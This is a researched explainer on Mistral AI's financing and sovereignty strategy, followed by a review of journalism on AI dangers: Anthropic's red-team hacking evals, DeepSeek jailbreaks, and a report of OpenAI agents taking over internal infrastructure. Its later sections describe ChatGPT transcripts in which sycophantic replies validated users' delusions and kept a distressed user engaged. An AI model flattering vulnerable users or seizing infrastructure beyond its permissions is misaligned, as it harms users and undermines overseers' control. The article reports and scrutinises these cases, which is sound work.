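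In March 2026, seven banks, including the state investment bank Bpifrance, lent Mistral about $830 million for a data center at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris. Linklaters, which advised the banks, described the loan as "limited recourse", meaning that the lenders rely mainly on the project for repayment and have only a limited claim on the rest of the company. The loan covered 13,800 chips, about a quarter fewer than Mensch had announced, but they were Nvidia's newer GB300 model. Quartz reported the site's capacity as 44 megawatts, slightly more than planned but less than a twentieth of what Fluidstack had promised at Bosquel.

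The June 2025 story has held up better than the other two. Three months after it appeared, Mistral raised €1.7 billion in a round led by ASML, the Dutch maker of machines that print advanced chips, according to Caisse des Dépôts' *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025). By September 2026 the company was on track for $1 billion in annual recurring revenue by the end of the year, its chief financial officer, Johan Bergqvist, told Reuters' Howcroft and Landauro. Annual recurring revenue is current contracts projected over a full year, so it may not be the same measure as the $100 million figure, but a roughly tenfold increase in 18 months is too large to be an accounting difference.

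The Trump administration also gave European customers a new reason for distrust in June 2026, when it used export controls to briefly limit international use of Anthropic's most advanced models. The order caused alarm abroad, according to *French AI Mistral raises $3.5 bn amidst strategy shift* (2026), a New York Times article republished by the Oman Observer.

### Superintelligence and a change of strategy

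In May 2026 Schechner reported that Mistral was talking about superintelligence, AI that would far surpass human abilities. This was a change for Mensch, who had called tech chiefs' obsession with AI outsmarting humans a "very religious" fascination, according to a February 2025 Fortune headline. Schechner also reported Mistral's deals with Airbus and BMW, and identified investment as the main obstacle to its ambitions.

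Mistral's own announcement of those deals, *AI Now Summit 2026* (2026), left out superintelligence. It described AI for designing aircraft and simulating car crashes, work for ASML on high-performance parts, and a 10-megawatt data center at Les Ulis, near Paris. It also promised "measurable impact" and full control over data. The announcement is consistent with Schechner's story, since a company can sell crash simulations now and hope for superintelligence later, but the two accounts are meant for different people. BMW's engineers have little use for superintelligence, while a company that wants billions from investors has to explain why it could still matter in a race with OpenAI. Schechner's story is more informative because it reported both the ambition and the lack of money.

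In September, Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, bringing its total since 2023 to about €6 billion. Orrick called the round the largest equity round ever completed by a European technology company. Investment was indeed the obstacle, and the round reduced it but came nowhere near removing it, since Anthropic had raised roughly $125 billion.

Mistral had already changed its strategy the month before. Its *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026) set out a plan to offer other developers' open models alongside its own and to build up to a gigawatt of computing capacity by 2030. Customers will be able to choose Chinese models, including Z.ai's. Stanciuc's *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (2026) reports that ASML, the shipping company CMA CGM and three other European organizations bought multi-year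 "units" of computing that Mistral has yet to build. These commitments make it easier to borrow for construction, but ASML is also a Mistral shareholder, so its purchase isn't entirely independent evidence of demand.

The New York Times saw the plan as a retreat from competing so directly with Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek, after Mistral had struggled for months to keep pace. Mistral described the same round as a way to "significantly expand" its frontier research, in a press release that StorageNewsletter reprinted as *Mistral Raises €3 Billion to Make Sovereign, Open-Weight AI the Technology Frontier* (2026). Mistral still builds models, and in October it said that its new Large 4 had reached "frontier" performance among open models in coding and cyber defense, according to a headline in Fortune. That comparison excludes the closed American systems that Mensch compared himself with in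 2024.

### How sovereign is it?

Mensch's case for sovereign AI is strongest for models, because a company that has downloaded an open model to its own servers can keep using it whatever the developer or a foreign government later decides. Customers who use a closed model over the internet can lose access overnight, as some of Anthropic's customers did in June 2026. Soon afterwards, Bergqvist said companies were coming to Mistral because they wanted "to be in control of their own AI transformation", which addresses that risk.

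The case is much weaker for computing. Every large data center in these stories runs on chips from Nvidia, an American company whose exports the US government can restrict. Chips already in a French building would keep working after an export ban, but Mistral would be unable to grow, and within a few years its equipment would fall behind. ASML's chipmaking machines give Europe some bargaining power, but no European company makes a substitute for Nvidia's chips.

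Mistral also sells its European computing capacity to American companies. Some of the capacity at Bruyères-le-Châtel will go to Nvidia, according to Gide, a law firm that worked on the loan. On July 13, 2026, *France's energy advantage is its AI edge, if it keeps it* (Stan, 2026) reported Mistral's argument that France should reserve its cheap nuclear power for European firms and not sell it to US tech giants. According to the companies' joint release, distributed by AAP, Microsoft agreed eight days later to spend billions of dollars on Mistral's computing infrastructure in Europe, which will use thousands of Nvidia's latest chips.

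Mistral can answer that it owns the equipment and that Microsoft's payments help a European company build more. Selling capacity to the richest buyers may be the only way to pay for it, because European capital is so scarce. But European customers can't use those chips while Microsoft is renting them from Mistral, and the power they consume goes to an American cloud business. Mensch's version of sovereignty depends on who owns the building and who can switch off the model. On both counts Mistral's customers are better off than with an American supplier, but they still depend on Nvidia for the next generation of machines.

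## AI labs, dangerous capabilities and harm to chatbot users

Schechner's other reporting on AI companies is about the harm their models could do. It began with the risk that someone might use a model to cause a catastrophe, and by 2025 it had turned to ordinary users who talked to a chatbot for hours and lost touch with reality.

### Anthropic's Frontier Red Team

In December 2024, Schechner profiled the Frontier Red Team at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, in *Their Job Is to Push Computers Toward AI Doom*. A red team tries to make a system do harm so that its makers can find the dangers before others do. Anthropic's team had grown to 11 people, according to a summary in Ben's Bites. Logan Graham had led it since November 2022, according to the résumé that Graham (2025) submitted to a House committee.

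Schechner watched Newton Cheng, who ran the cybersecurity tests, start a thousand copies of a Claude model with instructions to break into a computer or website and steal data. The targets were simulations, and within minutes a copy reported success. The team had run thousands of such evals, structured tests of what a model can or will do, on a new Claude model that October. Other evals measured whether the model could help an amateur make a biological or chemical weapon, and whether it could do long programming and research tasks on its own, which might eventually allow a model to improve or copy itself. Anthropic compares the results with thresholds in its safety policy, and a model that crosses one needs stronger safeguards before release. The October model stayed below the thresholds.

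If Claude breaks into a simulated server in a test like this, it has shown that it can, but a failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because the testers may have given it poor instructions or too little time. A finding that the model is safe therefore depends on how hard the testers tried, and these testers worked for the company that wanted to sell it. The article's subheading said that across the industry it was "largely up to companies" to determine whether their AI could do superhuman harm. British and American government institutes had also tested the October model, but only because Anthropic let them.

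Fortune (2025) reported that the red team belongs to Anthropic's policy division and, unlike similar groups at other labs, has an explicit duty to publicize its findings. A warning about what Claude can do informs the public, but it also advertises Claude. That is a good reason to want someone else to check the findings, even though they may well be right.

Since then the models have become much more capable. In March 2025, Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) described "early warning" signs, including expert-level knowledge in some areas of biology, but judged that models did not yet substantially raise national-security risks. Two months later the company released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against weapons misuse, because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. In April 2026 it held Claude Mythos Preview back from general release because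 of the model's hacking ability. It gave Mythos first to selected companies, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, so they could develop defenses, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*. The US Treasury and the Federal Reserve reportedly warned major banks about the model, according to Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?*

The Mythos case shows that a company will sometimes delay a product because of its own test results. But Anthropic also chose which companies got the model first, and no law specified how it should choose.

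State laws now require somewhat more. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act will add similar requirements in January 2027. Illinois went further and became the first state to require annual independent audits, which will begin in 2028. In Europe, the AI Act already requires developers of the most powerful models to test them.

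The federal government has been less orderly. When it used export controls against Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June 2026, Kahn (2026) argued in *Decision on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* that the United States now had a licensing regime it didn't want to admit to. That summer the White House finalized a framework for voluntary testing before release. Both sides of the regulation debate opposed the framework, according to Transformer's *A secret AI framework won’t work*. In the same issue, Transformer noted that OpenAI had revealed more about how its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, had coordinated and taken over internal infrastructure. The red team had been testing for that kind of behavior in simulations less than two years earlier.

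The 2024 article's point still mostly holds. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model's hacking skills on simulated networks, but Anthropic decided under its own policy that it could release the model.

Schechner's *DeepSeek offers bioweapon, self-harm information* (February 2025) reported that the Chinese app DeepSeek was more likely than its leading American competitors to give instructions for modifying bird flu, write a manifesto defending Hitler or plan a campaign promoting self-harm to teenagers. *Dangerous Content Can Be Coaxed From DeepSeek* (2025), a Wall Street Journal podcast episode, said this was because DeepSeek was more vulnerable to jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training.

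### The ChatGPT transcripts

ChatGPT users can share a conversation by creating a public link, and until the summer of 2025 they could also let search engines list it. Schechner had been talking to academics and doctors about chatbot-related mania when he heard that a huge number of these conversations were on the open web. He asked Sam Kessler, a data reporter in New York, to help find and collect them, according to the Online Journalism Awards entry.

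Their article, *"I Feel Like I'm Going Crazy": ChatGPT Fuels Delusional Spirals*, appeared in August 2025. They analyzed 96,000 ChatGPT transcripts that users had shared between May 2023 and that month. According to the extracts in Slashdot's *WSJ Finds 'Dozens' of Delusional Claims from AI Chats*, they reviewed more than 100 unusually long transcripts and identified dozens with delusional characteristics. In one chat of several hundred queries, ChatGPT claimed to be in contact with extraterrestrials and called the user a "Starseed" from the planet Lyra. In another, from late July, it predicted that the Antichrist would cause a financial apocalypse within two months.

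Landymore's *Leaked Logs Show ChatGPT Coaxing Users Into Psychosis* highlights a nearly five-hour exchange about physics in which ChatGPT helped a user invent something called "The Orion Equation". When the user wanted a break because they were "going crazy thinking about this", ChatGPT kept the conversation going by replying that some of history's greatest ideas had come from outside academia.

Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, explains much of this. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people like agreement. A chatbot also bases each reply on the conversation so far, so once it has endorsed a strange idea, it bases later replies partly on that endorsement. Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, described a feedback loop in which the chatbot affirms fantastical views and then amplifies them. Etienne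 Brisson, founder of the support group the Human Line Project, also blamed ChatGPT's memory, which carries details about a user from one conversation to the next. He said this makes people feel "seen, heard, validated".

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The new version validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began withdrawing it three days later. Expert testers had said before the release that the model's behavior "felt slightly off", but OpenAI released it because people who tried it liked it. OpenAI had no deployment evals for sycophancy, as it admitted in a statement quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, although it was already testing its models for help with bioweapons.

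The Journal's numbers can't establish a rate of harm. If "dozens" meant 36, that would be about a third of the long chats the reporters reviewed, or less than 0.04% of all the chats they collected. Neither figure is the share of ChatGPT users who become delusional, because the reporters reviewed the longest conversations, where they expected trouble. Everyone in the collection had also chosen to share a chat, so it wasn't the "random assortment" Landymore called it. Someone who believes they have overturned physics has a strong reason to share a chat, while someone frightened or ashamed does not, so it isn't clear whether public chats contain too many delusions or too few.

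A transcript also doesn't show what happened to the user. Some users may have been writing fiction or testing the chatbot, and the Journal cautiously described users who "appeared to believe" the claims. The Human Line Project's 59 cases are similarly limited, because they include only people who came forward. The transcripts do establish that ChatGPT repeatedly wrote such things, because they record its exact words rather than a troubled user's memory of them.

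The companies responded the same week. OpenAI acknowledged rare cases in which ChatGPT "fell short at recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency", and said it would prompt users to take breaks. It also said its new model, GPT-5, was less sycophantic. Anthropic said it had changed Claude's instructions so that it would point out flaws in users' theories instead of validating them, and avoid reinforcing beliefs that seemed to come from mania or psychosis.

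The Journal's chatbot coverage was a finalist for the Online Journalism Awards' prize for technology reporting by a large newsroom, but it did not win. The entry covers work by Schechner, Kessler and Julie Jargon, the paper's family and technology columnist. Jargon and Kessler, not Schechner, documented the case of Stein-Erik Soelberg, a Connecticut man who killed his mother and himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. The entry describes the transcript investigation as the first deep mainstream report on AI psychosis, which somewhat overstates its novelty, since Kashmir Hill had described several cases in *The New York Times* that June.

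### What psychiatrists said

"AI psychosis" is an informal term, not a diagnosis, for delusions that appear or worsen during long chatbot use. In December 2025 Jargon and Schechner reported in *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Say Doctors* that leading psychiatrists increasingly thought chatbots might be connected to some cases of psychosis. The doctors had seen or reviewed the files of dozens of patients whose symptoms followed long, delusion-filled conversations. Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, had treated 12 such patients in the hospital and three more as outpatients. He called the technology "complicit" because, although it might not introduce a delusion, it accepts what the person believes and reflects it back.

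The article also cited OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of a mental-health emergency related to psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is 560,000 people.

The alarming estimate of 560,000 users counts people who may be ill, whatever the cause. Schizophrenia alone affects roughly one person in 300, which would be more than 2.5 million people in a population of 800 million. Many people with psychotic illnesses use ChatGPT, and some would show signs of illness in their messages even if the chatbot did them no harm. The estimate is also sensitive to detection errors. A detector that wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000 would produce about 400,000 of the 560,000. The detector could also miss people who are ill but whose messages don't reveal it, and the total over a year could be larger because the estimate covers a single week.

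Individual cases don't establish the cause either. San Francisco doctors described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she could reach her dead brother through ChatGPT. The chatbot told her, "You're not crazy." She was also taking prescription stimulants and had barely slept, and either can contribute to psychosis. She recovered with treatment, then relapsed after stopping her antipsychotic medication and resuming both the stimulants and her use of the chatbot.

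Morrin and his colleagues found clear delusions in the cases they analyzed, but none of the hallucinations or disordered thinking that would suggest a chronic illness such as schizophrenia. This gives some support to the idea that chatbots can draw in people who weren't already seriously ill. Another researcher, Chancellor, said in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* that "AI can spark the downward spiral" but doesn't create the biological conditions that make someone prone to delusions. A counselor told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that "one or two or five cases" couldn't establish a direct correlation, but that the pattern needed close study.

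OpenAI told the Journal that it was still training ChatGPT to recognize when users are distressed, calm the conversation and guide them toward help in the real world. In October it had said that an update to GPT-5 cut unsatisfactory answers in difficult mental-health conversations by 65% to 80%. OpenAI designed and graded the test behind those figures itself, much as Anthropic's red team did with Claude.

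Researchers have since analyzed 19 of the conversations more closely and found that they spun out of control when the chatbot failed to push back as a person would, according to CBS News. That agrees with what Schechner and Kessler saw in their transcripts. A study of conversations that went wrong can explain how that happens, but it can't show how often. To measure that, researchers would need to follow similar groups of heavy users and non-users long enough to compare how many in each had a first episode of psychosis.

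### GPT-4o and the "adult mode"

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Officials had said in internal meetings that they found it difficult to contain the model's potential for harm, Schechner reported in a story that To Vima republished as *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*. Only 0.1% of users still chatted with it each day, possibly hundreds of thousands of people. They had to pay at least $20 a month and select the old model from a menu for every new chat, so they were presumably very attached to it. Munmun De Choudhury, a Georgia Tech professor on a well-being council convened by OpenAI, called the model "very sycophantic".

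The story disclosed that the Journal's owner, News Corp, has a content-licensing deal with OpenAI. The coverage shows little sign of soft treatment of OpenAI, though the deal gives readers a reason to watch for it.

OpenAI's council was also central to an article Schechner wrote with Georgia Wells in March 2026. Like the Facebook Files, it relied on evidence of what people inside a company had told its leaders. The previous October, OpenAI's Sam Altman had announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults, without first telling his staff, according to The Decoder. When OpenAI briefed the council on this "adult mode" in January, it objected unanimously. Members argued that AI erotica could encourage unhealthy emotional dependence and that minors would find ways to access it. One brought up users who had died by suicide after becoming intensely attached to ChatGPT, and said the new feature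 could turn it into a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI intended to go ahead anyway, and the council already knew this, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*.

OpenAI's software for estimating a user's age had classified about 12% of minors as adults. At that rate, it would have misclassified about 12 million of the roughly 100 million people under 18 who used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI could have made the software stricter, but it would then have mistaken more adults for minors, and those adults would have had to prove their age or be treated as minors.

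OpenAI answered that adult mode would produce text only, with no explicit images, audio or video. A spokesperson described the result as smut rather than pornography, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. These limits did not address the advisers' main objection, because the users they worried about had become attached to ChatGPT through conversation, which adult mode would still offer.

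Later that month OpenAI shelved the plan indefinitely. It said it wanted to do long-term research on how intimate chats affect users, according to Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026). The Journal's article may have added to the pressure, but it was not the only factor. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) lists objections from several groups, and OpenAI shut down its video app, Sora, the same week. In September the feature still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

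ChatGPT's safety for minors remained in question after OpenAI dropped erotica. Bonifacic (2026) reports in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* that in October the advocacy group Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens and rated it an "unacceptable risk", with failures in five key areas.

### An essay about his own use of AI

Schechner gave his clearest opinion of AI in a 2025 first-person essay for the Journal, *How I Realized AI Was Making Me Stupid—and What I Do Now*. Although he speaks fluent French, he had used ChatGPT to help write an email to his son's basketball coach. He began to rely on AI for other emails, summaries of legal documents and even texts to friends, according to RNZ's *Realizing AI can make us dumber. So what now?* (2025). After a while, French words came to him less easily.

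This is one man's impression, with nothing to compare it against, and a second language can get rusty for many reasons. His complaint is much milder than anything in the transcripts he had studied, and he bases it on his own habits, without calling for a law or accusing a company. But he describes a drawback that a red team or a leaked memo would be unlikely to reveal, because nothing had gone wrong in the conversations and the email to the coach was presumably fine.
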